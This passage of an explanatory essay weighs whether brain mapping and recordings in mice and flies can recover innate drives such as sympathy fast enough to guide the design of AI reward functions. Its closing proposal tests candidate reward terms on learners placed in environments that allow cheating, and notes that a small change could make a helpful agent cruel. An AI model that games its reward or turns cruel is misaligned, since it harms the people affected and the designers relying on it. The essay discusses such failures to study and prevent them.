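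There are 262,143 possible barcodes, so in a whole mouse brain about 270 neurons would share each one, and the software would still have to use their shapes and positions to tell them apart. The pilot also covered only 0.01 cubic millimetres of a brain that measures about 500. Marblestone and Payne's schedule calls for 10 cubic millimetres in the first year, a thousand times the pilot's volume, and a whole mouse brain by the end of the second, a further fiftyfold increase.

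This seems very optimistic, and both authors have a stake in the method, since Marblestone co-founded the organization that set up E11 Bio. E11 Bio (2024) also expected to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least 100-fold, but the pilot measured tracing accuracy, not cost.

Most of the tests need recordings from living animals as well as a map. Schons reports that researchers can record about one million of a mouse's neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million 200 times a second, the rate he considers necessary, would produce 700 times as much data. He expects this to remain impossible in mammals even after software has largely taken over proofreading. Recording only the reward circuits would be far easier, but they lie deep in the brain and are hard to reach with microscopes.

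### Mapping progress in 2026

In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and took about four years. A mouse has over 400 times as many neurons, and they are bigger and more branched. The largest detailed mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 1/500 of the brain. It took over 150 scientists more than seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*.

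Google Research plans to map a young zebrafish and part of a mouse brain next. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Institutional support for mapping mammals has been uneven. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the US government cancelled two grants for mapping mouse brains, worth more than $4 million in total. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Janelia is closing its rodent laboratories over about three years and turning to a transparent fish. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (October 2026) describes a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the female fly map. He wants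 to make smaller maps for researchers who lack the equipment, rather than another enormous one.

### Is neuroscience too slow?

The obvious objection is that powerful AI will arrive before any of this is ready. If Congress funded Marblestone and Payne's proposal from the start of 2027 and the work stayed on schedule, the first mouse map would be due at the end of 2028, labelled reward circuits at the end of 2029, and all five brains by the end of 2031. Wellcome's target of 10 to 15 years, counted from 2023, falls between 2033 and 2038.

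If the fastest forecasts are right, even the quickest of these plans would finish too late. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May, according to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system later, in October 2032, ten months after the five maps would be finished.

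The slowest forecasts leave much more time. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. Those dates assume that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, and they define it as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. On those dates, Wellcome's schedule would leave at least nine years for the tests. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Designers may also need to choose a reward function well before AI meets that high standard.

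Recovering a reward function also takes more work after the map is finished. The first complete map of a fly's brain appeared as a preprint in 2023, and three years later nobody can write down the fly's reward function.

### Partial maps and faster neuroscience

One reply to the objection is that a safer AI may not need a complete map. Byrnes thinks that innate drives come from less than a tenth of the human brain. A tenth of a mouse brain is about 50 cubic millimetres, three times the volume NIH hopes to scan by 2028. Researchers also found the mouse circuits for loneliness and mating without a whole-brain map. But many neurons run long distances, so a map of one region shows fibres entering and leaving but not where they start or end. A drive that depends on learned concepts, such as sympathy for a friend, would also involve the cortex.

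Another reply is that AI will speed up the neuroscience. It already has in proofreading, which was the largest cost in Wellcome's estimate. Schons doubts that the gains will extend to the whole process, because much of it is physical work on tissue that takes as long as the chemistry requires. If such work takes up half of a five-year project, making everything else a hundred times faster would still leave just over two and a half years. Studies of development also have to wait for animals to grow up. And an AI good enough to transform neuroscience might already be powerful enough to need a safe reward function itself.

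Researchers could save time by starting with the designer's test, which needs no brain data. They could write down several plausible versions of sympathy or satiety now, train strong learners on each in worlds that allow cheating, and see which versions fail. Neuroscientists could then see which details of the real circuits are worth investigating. For instance, if small changes in the friend-or-enemy term turned a helpful agent into a cruel one, that term would be the first to investigate.
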